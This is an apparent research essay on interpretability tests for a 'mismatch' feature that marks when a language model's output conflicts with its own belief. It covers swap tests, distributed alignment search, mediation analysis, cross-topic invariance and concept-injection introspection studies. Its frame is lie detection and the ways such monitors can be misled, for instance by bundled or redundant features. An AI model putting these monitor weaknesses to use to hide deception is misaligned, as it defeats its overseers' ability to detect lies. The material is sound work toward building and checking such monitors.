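Swapping a belief feature produces the same report as swapping a mismatch variable in 8 of the 16 pairs. These are the pairs in which base and source share an output, because *b*′ XOR *o* equals *b*′ XOR *o*′ when *o* = *o*′ and is its opposite otherwise. A belief feature therefore scores 100% if the experimenter swaps only between runs with the same output, but 0% between runs with different outputs. Testing only runs with the same output is an easy mistake, since identical outputs keep the tokens aligned and holding the output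 fixed is correct when patching a belief.

This candidate's average of 50% is no better than that of a candidate the network ignores. Swapping an ignored candidate leaves the report unchanged, which is also correct for 8 pairs, those in which the two runs have the same mismatch.

In 4 of the 16 pairs, base and source come from the same cell. Every hypothesis predicts no change for these pairs, so they can't distinguish between the hypotheses, but they show whether swapping itself disturbs the report. Among the other 12 pairs, a belief feature matches the mismatch prediction in only 4.

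No single source is enough. Suppose the base model believes the poverty claim and affirms it. If the source differs only in output, the report changes whether the candidate is an output feature or a mismatch variable. If the source differs only in belief, the report changes whether the candidate is a belief feature or a mismatch variable. If it differs in both, the report changes if the candidate is a belief feature or an output feature, but not if it is a mismatch variable. The pattern to look for is therefore a report that changes with either difference alone but not with both together, which only a mismatch variable or a bundle produces.

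In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of breakdown into a general method. They link two inputs if swapping between them gives the predicted result in both directions, then search for groups in which nearly every pair is linked. In one test, they trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C were comparisons between tokens. One location appeared to hold the value of the whole formula, with accuracy of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, one with "A and B" false and one with it true, and swaps worked within each group but mostly failed between them. When "A and B" is false, the formula has the same value as C, and a separate search located C at the same token and layer.

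The groups would show what a mismatch candidate really is. The runs group by output if it is a belief feature, by belief if it is an output feature, and by mismatch if the network ignores it.

High accuracy within a group can be very weak evidence, though. Li and colleagues also tested a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. On held-out examples, it scored 14.3% overall but about 98% on swaps between two English-speaking cities and on swaps between two Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so a subspace with no effect on the answer would score just as well.

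### An effect is not enough

An experiment on a relation with the same mathematical form as mismatch suggests that showing the candidate influences the report is not enough. In *Shared relations, specific choices*, Shu (2026) gave three small models facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" and asked for one entity's colour. Shu split the activations into a part for each entity's colour and an interaction part, whose sign depends on whether the two colours match. In the models' middle layers, the interaction part made up between 49% and 82% of the three parts' combined squared length.

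The interaction also affected the output. When Shu removed it and then restored a direction learned from other examples, the output moved back towards its original value, more than it did with a reversed or random direction. Nobody had asked the model whether the colours matched, however. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same vector at the same strength pushed the model's choice in opposite directions in two prompt formats. Evidently, a component that encodes a relation can be large and active without later layers using it to answer a yes-or-no question about that relation. The swap test therefore requires the right report in each pair, not just a change in the output.

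### Why a bundle passes

A candidate that bundles the belief and the output matches the mismatch prediction in all sixteen pairs. Swapping the whole candidate brings over both the source's belief and the source's output, so when later layers compare them, they compute the source's mismatch. More examples or better-matched prompts would not distinguish the two causal models, because both predict the same result for every possible swap of the whole candidate.

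Even a one-dimensional candidate can be a bundle of belief and output. Suppose that belief *b* and output *o* are coded as ±1, and the network stores 2*b* + *o* along a single direction. The value is 3 or −3 when belief and output match, and 1 or −1 when they don't. A later layer can detect mismatches with only a few neurons by checking whether the value lies between −2 and 2. Swapping this direction gives the right report every time, even though its value reveals both the belief and the output.

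Training a linear probe for mismatch wouldn't find such a direction, because no single threshold along it separates mismatched runs from matched ones, but a search that optimises the results of swaps could. The experimenter can detect such a direction by plotting the candidate's value in each cell. A mismatch variable should have one value in both matched cells and another in both mismatched cells.

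If the candidate has several dimensions, it may encode the belief and the output along different directions, which the experimenter can then separate.

### How distributed alignment search finds a subspace

The splitting test comes from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). Earlier work on swaps assumed that each variable in a causal model would occupy its own set of neurons. DAS instead searches for directions that may span many neurons.

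Geiger and colleagues explain the need for this with a tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*" for inputs coded as 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons have the values *h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and *h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*, and the output is "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. The network has a separate variable for *p*, but it is spread across both neurons, since 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ equals *p*. Let the base input be *p* = 0, *q* = 1 and the source input *p* = 1, *q* = 1. Copying *p* from source to base should make the output true. Copying only the first neuron brings the sum to 1.54, so the output stays false, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network has no separate variable for *p*. Swapping along the direction 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ instead brings the sum to 1.88, and the output becomes true.

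For a larger network, DAS finds the directions by training. The experimenter writes a causal model, picks a layer, and sets the number of dimensions for each variable. DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activations. It swaps the chosen dimensions between a base run and a source run, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the network's output with the causal model's output after the corresponding swap, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's weights stay frozen.

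Geiger and colleagues found that the search could raise accuracy above chance even in an untrained network if the hidden layer was large enough. A learned subspace therefore needs its own controls.

### Equality held together and entailment came apart

In the first of the paper's two experiments, a small feed-forward network received four objects *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, each represented by a random vector. It had to decide whether the pairs (*w*, *x*) and (*y*, *z*) were both equal or both unequal, which can be written as (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*). The correct answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, and "false" for A, B, C, C. The network learned the task perfectly. In its first layer, DAS found subspaces that behaved like the variables "*w* = *x*" and "*y* = *z*", with an accuracy of up to 100% when it aligned both at once.

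The other experiment used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. In about half the examples, a negation reversed the direction of the inference. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word entails the second".

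So far the results for the two networks look alike. Geiger and colleagues then froze each rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace already found. The aim was to find half of that subspace that carried the identity of just one of the two items (the object *w* in the equality network, or one of the words in BERT). The table shows the range of accuracies over the layer and subspace sizes they tried. The two answers were equally common, so chance is about 0.5.

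| What the swapped subspace should carry | Equality network, layer 1 | BERT, layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both variables of the causal model | 0.88–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| One relation (*w* = *x*, or word entailment) | 0.85–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one item, from the whole layer | 0.49–0.52 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Identity of one item, from inside the relation's subspace | 0.50–0.51 | 0.97–0.98 |

The equality subspace could not be split in this way, but the entailment subspace split almost perfectly. The entailment subspace therefore recorded two words, from which later layers could compute the entailment. This makes it a bundle in this report's terms, although it had looked like a variable for entailment.

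Geiger and colleagues don't explain why the networks differed, but the tasks may account for it. The equality network had to handle objects it had never seen, so it couldn't memorise pairs, and a single layer of ordinary neurons can compare two numbers. The sum max(0, *w* − *x*) + max(0, *x* − *w*) equals |*w* − *x*|, which is zero only when the two are equal. Once the network has computed this for each coordinate, it no longer needs the objects themselves. Deciding whether a taxi is a car, however, takes knowledge about those particular words. BERT had three more layers after layer 9 in which to apply that knowledge, so it could carry the words forward.

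The accuracies are the best of three attempts, measured on the training data. This makes the success with BERT slightly less impressive but strengthens the negative result for equality, since the search found no part that worked even on the examples it was trained on. The negative result still covers only linear parts of half the original size, and only the identity of *w*.

### Splitting a mismatch candidate

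To apply the test to mismatch, the experimenter freezes the candidate and searches inside it for a part that carries only the belief. Swapping that part should give the report *b*′ XOR *o*. The experimenter then searches for a part that carries only the output, which should give *b* XOR *o*′ when swapped. Both searches should succeed if the candidate is a bundle with separate directions for belief and output, but neither should do better than 50% across the sixteen pairs if it is a mismatch variable. This is because swapping nothing gives the belief prediction only in the 8 pairs that share a belief, and swapping the whole variable gives it only in the 8 pairs that share an output.

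These 8 pairs with a shared output can mislead the search in the opposite direction from before. If the training data contain only these pairs, the whole mismatch variable satisfies the belief prediction, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that it contains a belief part. The search therefore needs many pairs whose outputs differ.

A bundle might also be spread over several tokens. The belief could be at the end of the user's question and the output at the end of the model's reply. The experimenter can then take the activations at each position from a different run. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such a combination a mosaic and describes using it to test whether a model stores a relationship separately from the names of the people in it. The test swaps the part of the activations for "Beth" with the corresponding part from a run about "Eve". If the relationship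 is stored separately, only the name attached to it should change.

Even if every attempt to split the candidate fails, it could still be a bundle of belief and output. The network might combine the two in a way that no rotation can separate, such as by storing 2*b* + *o* along a single line. A different test avoids this problem because it doesn't require splitting the candidate.

### Testing for side effects on belief

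A mismatch variable shouldn't carry the belief, so swapping it shouldn't change what the model believes. The experimenter can check this by asking a question whose answer depends only on the belief.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark around tests of this kind. To test whether a subspace of Llama2-7B holds only a city's continent, they replace its value in a run about Paris with its value from a run about Tokyo. If it does, the model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute correctly, the Isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged, and the overall score is their average. *SAEBench* (2025) applies the same test to the features of sparse autoencoders.

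Swapping a subspace that changes the intended attribute often changes other attributes too. When Huang and colleagues used ordinary DAS to find a feature for continent, swapping it also changed the time zone 62% of the time. On cities and other entities held out of the search, DAS scored 56.5% overall, compared with 40.5% for swapping the entire activation vector. Training DAS to also leave other attributes unchanged raised the score to 60.1%, but country and language remained hard to separate.

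A swap can have side effects even when two attributes don't share a subspace. If Paris were in Asia, its time zone would be different, and a model might infer this after the swap. The same can happen with mismatch. If the base model affirmed the poverty claim and the swap makes it represent a mismatch, it could infer from the two that the claim is false. Its answer about the poverty rate would then change even if the candidate carried no information about belief.

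For this reason, the source run should have the same mismatch value as the base run but the opposite belief. If the model believes a claim and affirms it in the base run, the source could be a run where it disbelieves a claim and denies it. A real mismatch variable has the same value in both runs, so swapping it should change nothing. If the candidate is instead a bundle of belief and output, the swap also carries over the source's belief and output. In both cases, the model's report of whether its belief and output conflict should stay the same, so a change in that report suggests that the swap damaged the computation.

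The experimenter then asks about the poverty rate itself, for example "Leaving aside what you wrote, was the rate above 5%?" If the answer shifts towards the source's belief, the candidate carries information about belief that the network uses, so it is not purely a mismatch variable.

### Why an unchanged answer proves less

If the answer doesn't shift, the candidate may not carry the belief, or the network may have other copies of it. In the second case, the model might use the bundle's copy only for the comparison with the output, and answer the question about the poverty rate from activations on the user's question or by recalling the figure again. The test can therefore provide evidence against a mismatch variable but can't confirm one.

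*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this problem with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both rocks hit it at once, and either would have been enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so removing one cause at a time shows no effect from either rock.

A circuit in GPT-2 small behaves somewhat like this. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary", and three attention heads contribute much to that output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the 2.57-point logit margin between the names by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups too causes 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

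*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes part of this explanation, arguing that some apparent repair comes from heads that already oppose one another in the intact model. Under both explanations, though, the effect of changing one component is a poor measure of what it contributes.

It is unclear how often two fully active copies mask each other's effects in language models. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large model and thought that when an effect has several causes, each usually adds some influence of its own. If so, swapping a bundle should shift the logits for the answer about the poverty rate at least a little. The experimenter should therefore measure the logits, because the shift may be too small to change the answer.

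The experimenter could also make a null result more informative by removing the belief from the other places where it is known to sit and then repeating the swap. If the candidate holds a hidden copy, its effect on the answer should grow. This adapts a method from Gong and colleagues, who find backup heads by measuring how much more a head matters once the primary heads are gone. Their method ranked the known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

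Alternatively, the base run could be about a country that doesn't exist, so that the model has no belief to compete with the swapped one. The experimenter would swap in the candidate from a run where the model believes a statement and affirms it, and then from a run where it disbelieves a statement and denies it. The reply matches the belief in both source runs, so a consistent difference between the resulting answers would have to come from belief or output. Repeating this with source runs that differ only in output would help to separate the two.

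### Mediation

The belief patch shows whether the belief affects the candidate, and the swap shows whether the candidate affects the report. Together, these results don't establish that the belief affects the report through the candidate. Mueller explains why with an example credited to the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save it. In a network, the patched belief might change the candidate while some other route has the decisive effect on the report.

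Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate step. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the method from medicine to the study of language models. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the aspirin may account for part of the drug's apparent effect. Finding out how much requires knowing how patients on the drug would have fared if they had taken only as much aspirin as they would have without it. Researchers can only estimate this in patients, but they can run a network as often as necessary and hold any part of it fixed.

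For a mismatch candidate, the experimenter needs three runs with the same prefilled reply:

1. Run the model unmodified, and record the candidate's value and the probability that the model reports a conflict.
2. Patch the belief and record the new probability.
3. Patch the belief again, but hold the candidate at its value from the unmodified run.

The swap formula covers the last step, with the patched run as the base and the unmodified run as the source.

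Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model reports a conflict 10% of the time at baseline, 80% after the patch, and 20% after the patch with the candidate held. The patch raised the probability by 70 percentage points, and holding the candidate removed 60 of them. The candidate therefore carried 60/70, or 86%, of the effect. The other 10 points came through some other route.

The share of the effect that the candidate carries depends on the scale. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, recommend the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of one answer divided by that of the other. In the invented example, the odds are 1/9 at baseline, 4 after the patch and 1/4 with the candidate held. The patch multiplies the odds by 36, which is a factor of 16 through the candidate times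 a factor of 2.25 around it. On the log scale, the candidate carries log 16/log 36, or 77%, of the effect. The two parts always add up to the total on this scale, even when the network is nonlinear, because the odds with the candidate held cancel out.

One can also run the test in reverse, giving the candidate its patched value while leaving the belief unchanged. Vig and colleagues define the indirect effect this way, and the result can be very different. If the candidate is one of two sources of information about the mismatch, each sufficient for the report, holding it at its old value changes nothing. It then seems to carry 0% of the effect, even though inserting its new value alone produces the full effect. A large gap between the two results is a sign of redundancy, so it makes sense to report both.

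Holding the candidate at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can recompute it from the patched belief. The remaining 10 points in the example might come from this recomputation rather than from a route that bypasses mismatch. The experimenter should hold the candidate at every later layer and token where it appears. Holding a random subspace of the same size should leave the report near 80%. If it doesn't, the drop to 20% may have come from disturbing the network.

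*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes complete mediation as a chain of three variables in which the input affects the output only through the middle one. A mismatch variable should completely mediate the effects of both changes in belief and changes in output. To test whether it mediates changes in output, the experimenter can replace the affirming reply with the denying one while holding the candidate at its value under the affirming reply. A belief feature would carry the effect of the belief patch just as well as a mismatch variable, but none of the effect of changing the reply. An output feature would do the reverse.

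Neither mediation of the report nor swapping the whole candidate exposes a bundle, because a bundle would carry both effects. The question about the poverty rate may help here too. If the candidate is a mismatch variable, the answer should still follow the patched belief when the belief is patched and the candidate is held at its old value. If the answer moves back towards the original belief, the candidate may be storing that belief. This is weaker evidence than the swap between runs with equal mismatch, because the model could again be inferring its belief from its reply and the old mismatch value.

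## Testing whether the feature is the same across contents

Every test so far could succeed on the poverty claim alone. A network might contain a variable that registers only conflicts between percentages. It would pass the swap test on any pair of leaflets about poverty, but a monitor that relied on it would miss a lie about who wrote *Middlemarch*. A mismatch feature in the full sense is content-invariant, meaning it has the same value and effect whatever the belief and output are about. Some generality seems plausible, since the heads that Kamath and colleagues found checking the colour of bananas also seemed to check sums.

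### What to vary

An experimenter can vary at least six aspects of the content. For each one, the last column gives a feature that could be mistaken for the mismatch feature if the experimenter kept that aspect fixed.

| Aspect | Example of a change | Feature that could pass otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The Moon's distance instead of the poverty rate | A comparison of percentages |
| Wording | "More than one person in twenty" for "above 5%" | A detector of particular phrases |
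| Negation | "The rate was not above 5%" | A belief or output feature |
| Language | A question in English and a reply in French | A comparison of matching words |
| Answer format | A letter or a full sentence instead of yes or no | A feature for the answer "no" |
| Cause of the mismatch | An incentive, a prefill or a slip instead of an instruction | A feature for the instruction to lie |

Each variation needs all four cells. If only the lies are in French, a probe can learn to detect French. The experimenter also has to measure the belief again in each language, because a model may know a fact in one language but not another.

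Negation is a particularly easy check. Like changing "above 5%" to "5% or below", it leaves the mismatch unchanged, so a candidate feature whose value reverses is tracking the belief or the output rather than the mismatch.

### Decoding across topics and acting across topics

Decoding is invariant if a probe fitted on some topics and then frozen still works on others. The effect is invariant if the network also uses the feature in the same way across topics. To test the effect, the experimenter takes the source run from one topic and the base run from another. For example, they copy the candidate's value from a lie about the poverty rate into an honest answer about the Moon, then ask the model whether the answer about the Moon is true. If the candidate is a mismatch variable, the model should now report a conflict. The predictions for the sixteen pairs are the same as before.

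Decoding is an easier test to pass than swapping. The four-cell data give a mismatch direction **w** for each topic. Suppose the directions for poverty and the Moon have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and the Moon's **w** is ten times as long as the standard deviation σ of the noise. Suppose also that neither belief nor output contributes anything along the poverty direction. The averages of the Moon's matched and mismatched runs differ by 2**w**, so they are 2 × 10σ × 0.3 = 6σ apart along the poverty direction. If the noise is normally distributed, a threshold halfway between them classifies 99.9% of runs correctly. But only 0.3² = 9% of the squared length of the Moon's difference lies along the poverty direction, so a swap along it would leave most of the difference in place.

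The experimenter can also compare the topics' directions, but noise in the estimates makes them look less alike than they are. If noise doubles the expected squared length of each estimate, two identical directions will have a measured cosine similarity of about 0.5 instead of 1. To correct for this, the experimenter can split each topic's data in half, estimate **w** from each half, and use the dot product of the two estimates in place of the squared length when computing the similarity.

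A state can also be easy to decode and still have no effect on the report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting language models with a pain state that changed their behaviour and remained decodable where they formed their answers. A model could learn to name the state without error. But in models without that training, no way of asking about the state raised the rate of reports above that in matched controls, except in one case, where the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

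A subspace can be swapped successfully between topics and still be a bundle. The entailment subspace that Geiger and colleagues found in BERT was a bundle, yet swapping it worked between sentences with different words. A bundle that held the poverty rate and the leaflet's figure could pass the swap test in the same way. To check for this, the experimenter can train a probe on the candidate subspace alone to distinguish runs about poverty from runs about the Moon. If the probe succeeds, the subspace carries more than mismatch.

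### Same and different in vision models

The most complete example comes from image models. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token. The models had to judge whether two objects were the same in both shape and colour. "Different" is the same kind of relation as mismatch, but between two objects instead of a belief and an output. With 16 shapes and 16 colours, there were 256 possible objects.

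In a harder task, each image contained two pairs of objects, and the model had to determine whether both pairs showed the same relation. A model has to identify the relation in each pair and then compare the two, so an experimenter can change one of these intermediate results. The equality network of Geiger and colleagues solved a similar problem.

The main results are for CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, which the researchers fine-tuned on each task. In CLIP's early layers, the patches of an object attended mostly to one another. Around the middle of the network, they began to attend to the other object.

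Lepori and colleagues used DAS to look for shape and colour in the early layers and found a separate subspace for each. They could change an object's colour, and so the model's judgement, without affecting the object's shape. In the simpler task, the source image always had the same correct answer as the base image, so the swap could not succeed by copying the answer. As a control, they took the colour or shape from the wrong object in the source image, and the swap then did no better than chance.

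They next asked whether the comparison worked only for colours and shapes that the model had seen. Starting from an image of two objects that differed in colour, they wrote one new vector into the colour subspace of both objects, which should make the model answer "same". Starting from two identical objects, they wrote in two different vectors, which should make it answer "different". They made the new vectors in four ways:

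- *Added* vectors were the sum of two objects' real representations.
- *Interpolated* vectors were the average of two real representations.
- *Sampled* vectors took each coordinate independently from the range of values seen in real representations.
- *Random* vectors took each coordinate from a standard normal distribution.

Added vectors worked best, followed by interpolated ones. Sampled vectors had limited success, and random ones had none. The interventions were most effective in layers 2 and 3, near the end of the stage in which the model processes each object separately. CLIP's comparison therefore extended beyond memorised matches between objects, but not to arbitrary vectors. The random vectors are a harsh test because the network never produces anything like them, and the sampled vectors lose any correlations between coordinates. A fair equivalent for mismatch would use invented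 countries and figures that the model can represent but has never seen together.

The harder task allowed a more direct test of the relation. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to classify pairs of objects as the same or different, which gave them one direction for "same" and another for "different". They then added the "different" direction to the model's representation of a pair of identical objects and checked whether the model treated the pair as different. At layer 5 of the 12-layer network (counting from zero), this reliably flipped the intermediate judgement. In deeper layers it mostly failed, although the probes there were just as accurate. As a control, they added the direction for the relation the pair already had, which had little effect at any layer.

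Attention between the two objects of a pair also peaked at layer 5. Perhaps the model computes the relation there, uses it soon afterwards, and leaves a copy that probes can still read. An experimenter who chose the layer by probe accuracy alone could easily have picked one where the direction no longer had any effect. Experimenters looking for a mismatch feature should therefore try the intervention at every layer before concluding that a direction has no effect.

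The result is close to what we would expect from a mismatch feature, because one direction worked for pairs of many shapes and colours. But the data for the probes covered all the shapes and colours, so the researchers did not test whether a direction found with one set of objects works on another. DINOv2, another pretrained model, also had directions that worked very well. But when Lepori and colleagues trained it on the simpler task and tested it on realistic images of objects on a table, it scored 48.0%, about chance, while CLIP scored 93.9%.

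The same intervention worked much less well in three other pretrained models. Halving or doubling the length of the added direction helped little in the two models where the researchers tried it. Yet the three models solved the harder task with 87.7% to 93.4% accuracy. A model can therefore judge a relation correctly in most cases without representing it the same way for all contents. Similarly, a language model that admits its lies on every topic might use a different mechanism for each topic.

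### Detection without identification

Researchers have studied a signal in language models that is unusually general but may have little to do with mismatch. In a separate experiment from the prefill one, Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The injected thought was a steering vector for a concept such as bread.

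Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

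Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of these guesses were "apple". It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. "Apple" seems to be a default for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the models could detect what had been injected, their wrong guesses should at least have been related to it. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

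Three further experiments separated detection from identification:

- When the researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the concept word, identification improved more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gain was 17.7 percentage points for identification and 11.4 for detection.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often after injections in later layers.
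- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

The injection might also make a model more inclined to say yes. The researchers found little sign of this on plain factual questions whose answer is no, although injected Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits 22.7% of the time. Questions that resembled the original prompt were a more serious problem. At one of the settings where detection seemed most genuine, Qwen claimed in 29% of replies to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it also said yes as often when asked about an injection into a different model as when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore base their claim on the layers and strengths at which reports about the model itself were clearly more common.

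They also withdrew part of an earlier interpretation. They had taken the gap between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence that the model has direct access to its own states. However, the prompts about another model were longer, and long prompts about the model itself lowered detection in much the same way. A smaller gap remained with a short prompt about another model, but wording mattered so much that they lost confidence in the conclusion.

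Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B and compared its answers about injections with its answers to factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift towards "yes" was almost identical for both kinds of question (*r* = 0.999). They then injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which it was, a task that a tendency to say yes cannot solve. The model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that this kind of test works in models with at least two or three billion parameters but not in models with one billion.

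A mismatch experiment could use the same format. The model would answer ten questions on different topics, one of them falsely, and then identify the answer that conflicts with its beliefs. This varies the topic within a single run and prevents a tendency to say yes from affecting the result.

Identification is sometimes better. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into an earlier turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and removed the injection before asking about it. From the model's late layers, they recovered up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept it was. Across 24 prompts, those that improved detection also tended to improve identification (*r* = 0.68), though two larger models showed no significant correlation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that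 this shows only that traces of the concept persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection.

### Many specific detectors and a shared second stage

A network can compute a general signal from very specific parts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to trace how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. Transcoders are networks that re-express part of a layer's computation as a large set of sparse features.

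The proposed mechanism for detecting an injected concept has two stages. Soon after the injection, features called evidence carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger. Different concepts activate different carriers. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to "granite", and one for astronomical phenomena responds to "constellations", while others respond to interjections and similar phrases. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and removing the top-ranked ones lowers detection only modestly. In later layers, a much smaller set of gate features promotes the answer "No" by default. The carriers suppress these gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

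The interventions support this order. When Macar and colleagues removed the carriers of the most important gate in six example concepts, the gate's activation roughly doubled. When they reset the top 200 gates to their values from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary ones produced detection in up to 25.1% of trials, so the gates account for only part of the effect. When a prefill made the model claim to have detected a concept, resetting the gates had a smaller effect on its ability to name the concept, which fell from 57.7% to 46.2%.

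The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that some concept vectors happen to point along a single direction that makes the model output "yes". They took the direction between the average vectors of the concepts the model usually detected and those it usually missed. They split each concept vector into its projection on this direction and a residual, then swapped one part at a time between the two groups.

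| Concept vectors | Original detection rate | After swapping the projection | After swapping the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Usually missed | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The projection and the residual mattered about equally. If the single direction controlled detection, swapping the projection should have reversed the rates and swapping the residual should have had no effect. Macar and colleagues also took pairs of detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, then the negative of that difference. In 23.3% of pairs, both injections triggered detection, which a readout along one direction cannot explain.

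A pair of carriers can make a gate respond to displacement in either direction along an axis. Let *x* be the activation's displacement along that axis. One carrier computes max(0, *x*), the other computes max(0, −*x*), and the gate computes 1 minus their sum, or zero if that is negative. The result is max(0, 1 − |*x*|), which is highest when the activation has not moved and falls as it moves in either direction. The response curves of real gates often have this shape.

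The same arrangement could produce a mismatch variable. The network might first have a separate detector for each topic, or for false denials and false affirmations, and combine them later. If each detector *c*₁, *c*₂, … equals 1 when it finds a conflict, a later gate could compute max(0, 1 − *c*₁ − *c*₂ − …), which is on by default and turns off for a conflict on any topic. A probe on the gate would then transfer between topics, but a probe on the early layers would not.

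Swaps between topics can also distinguish a general variable from a topic-specific detector, but the experimenter needs swaps both from lies into honest answers and from honest answers into lies. Suppose the candidate is really the detector for poverty. Turning it on in an honest run about the Moon shuts the gate off, so the model reports a conflict and the candidate appears to be general. Turning it off in a dishonest run about the Moon does nothing, because it was already off and the Moon detector is still on. A topic-specific detector can therefore create a report of conflict on another topic but cannot remove one, whereas a general variable should do both.

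The feature the experimenter is looking for lies after the network has combined the topics but before it has chosen a word. A later stage is not always a better candidate, because its features may represent the answer instead. Many of the gate features in Gemma, for example, respond to text that comes before or within negative answers, so they may represent the answer "No" more than the absence of an anomaly. A similar feature in a mismatch experiment would be the same for every topic but would fail when the experimenter changed the answer format.

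### How much invariance to require

The test should not require the feature to behave identically across contents. Gemma seems to use the same gates for all the injected concepts, yet it detected injections of "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never, because some concepts did not suppress the gates enough. A mismatch variable could likewise be weaker for obscure facts than for familiar ones. An average would hide such differences, so the experimenter should report results for each topic.

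It also helps to compare the effect of a swap between topics with the effect of a swap within one. If a swap within a topic shifts the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits by 4 and a swap between topics shifts it by 3, three quarters of the effect has transferred. There is no obvious threshold for this ratio, but it should be well above the ratio for the meaningless XORs used as a baseline for decoding. The experimenter should measure it on whole topics and languages that were not used to find the candidate.

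Experimenters should tolerate some variation in results with the wording of the follow-up question, since models' reports about their internal states depend heavily on it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that accuracy at detecting injections ranged from 50.1%, when they described the injection correctly with no further information, to 84%, when they asked only whether some concept seemed salient and added filler text. In the first case, the intermediate layers still contained a clear signal that faded just before the output. If a mismatch report fails under a new wording, the experimenter should check whether the candidate feature's value has changed too. If it hasn't, the problem is probably in how the model turns the signal into an answer.

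Whether the feature must be the same across different causes of the mismatch depends on the claim being tested. A network could have one variable for deliberate lies and another for slips, and later layers could use both. Neither would be a mismatch feature in the full sense, because each would cover only one cause. But a variable for deliberate lies that worked on every topic would still be very useful for monitoring.

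### General surprise

A signal could meet all these standards and still not represent mismatch. Lies, slips, prefills and injected activations are all unusual in some way, so a feature that detects anything unusual might respond to each of them in any language and on any topic. Greater invariance is not evidence against this explanation, because such a feature would probably be even more invariant than a mismatch feature.

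Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that the injection experiments cannot separate "someone changed my activations" from "my state is unusual", because when every trial is either normal or injected, both are true on the same trials. They added a third condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had distinguished injected trials from normal ones, often called these trials injections too. Even when given a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, both models failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test is not evidence of introspection, but they do not claim that models lack it.

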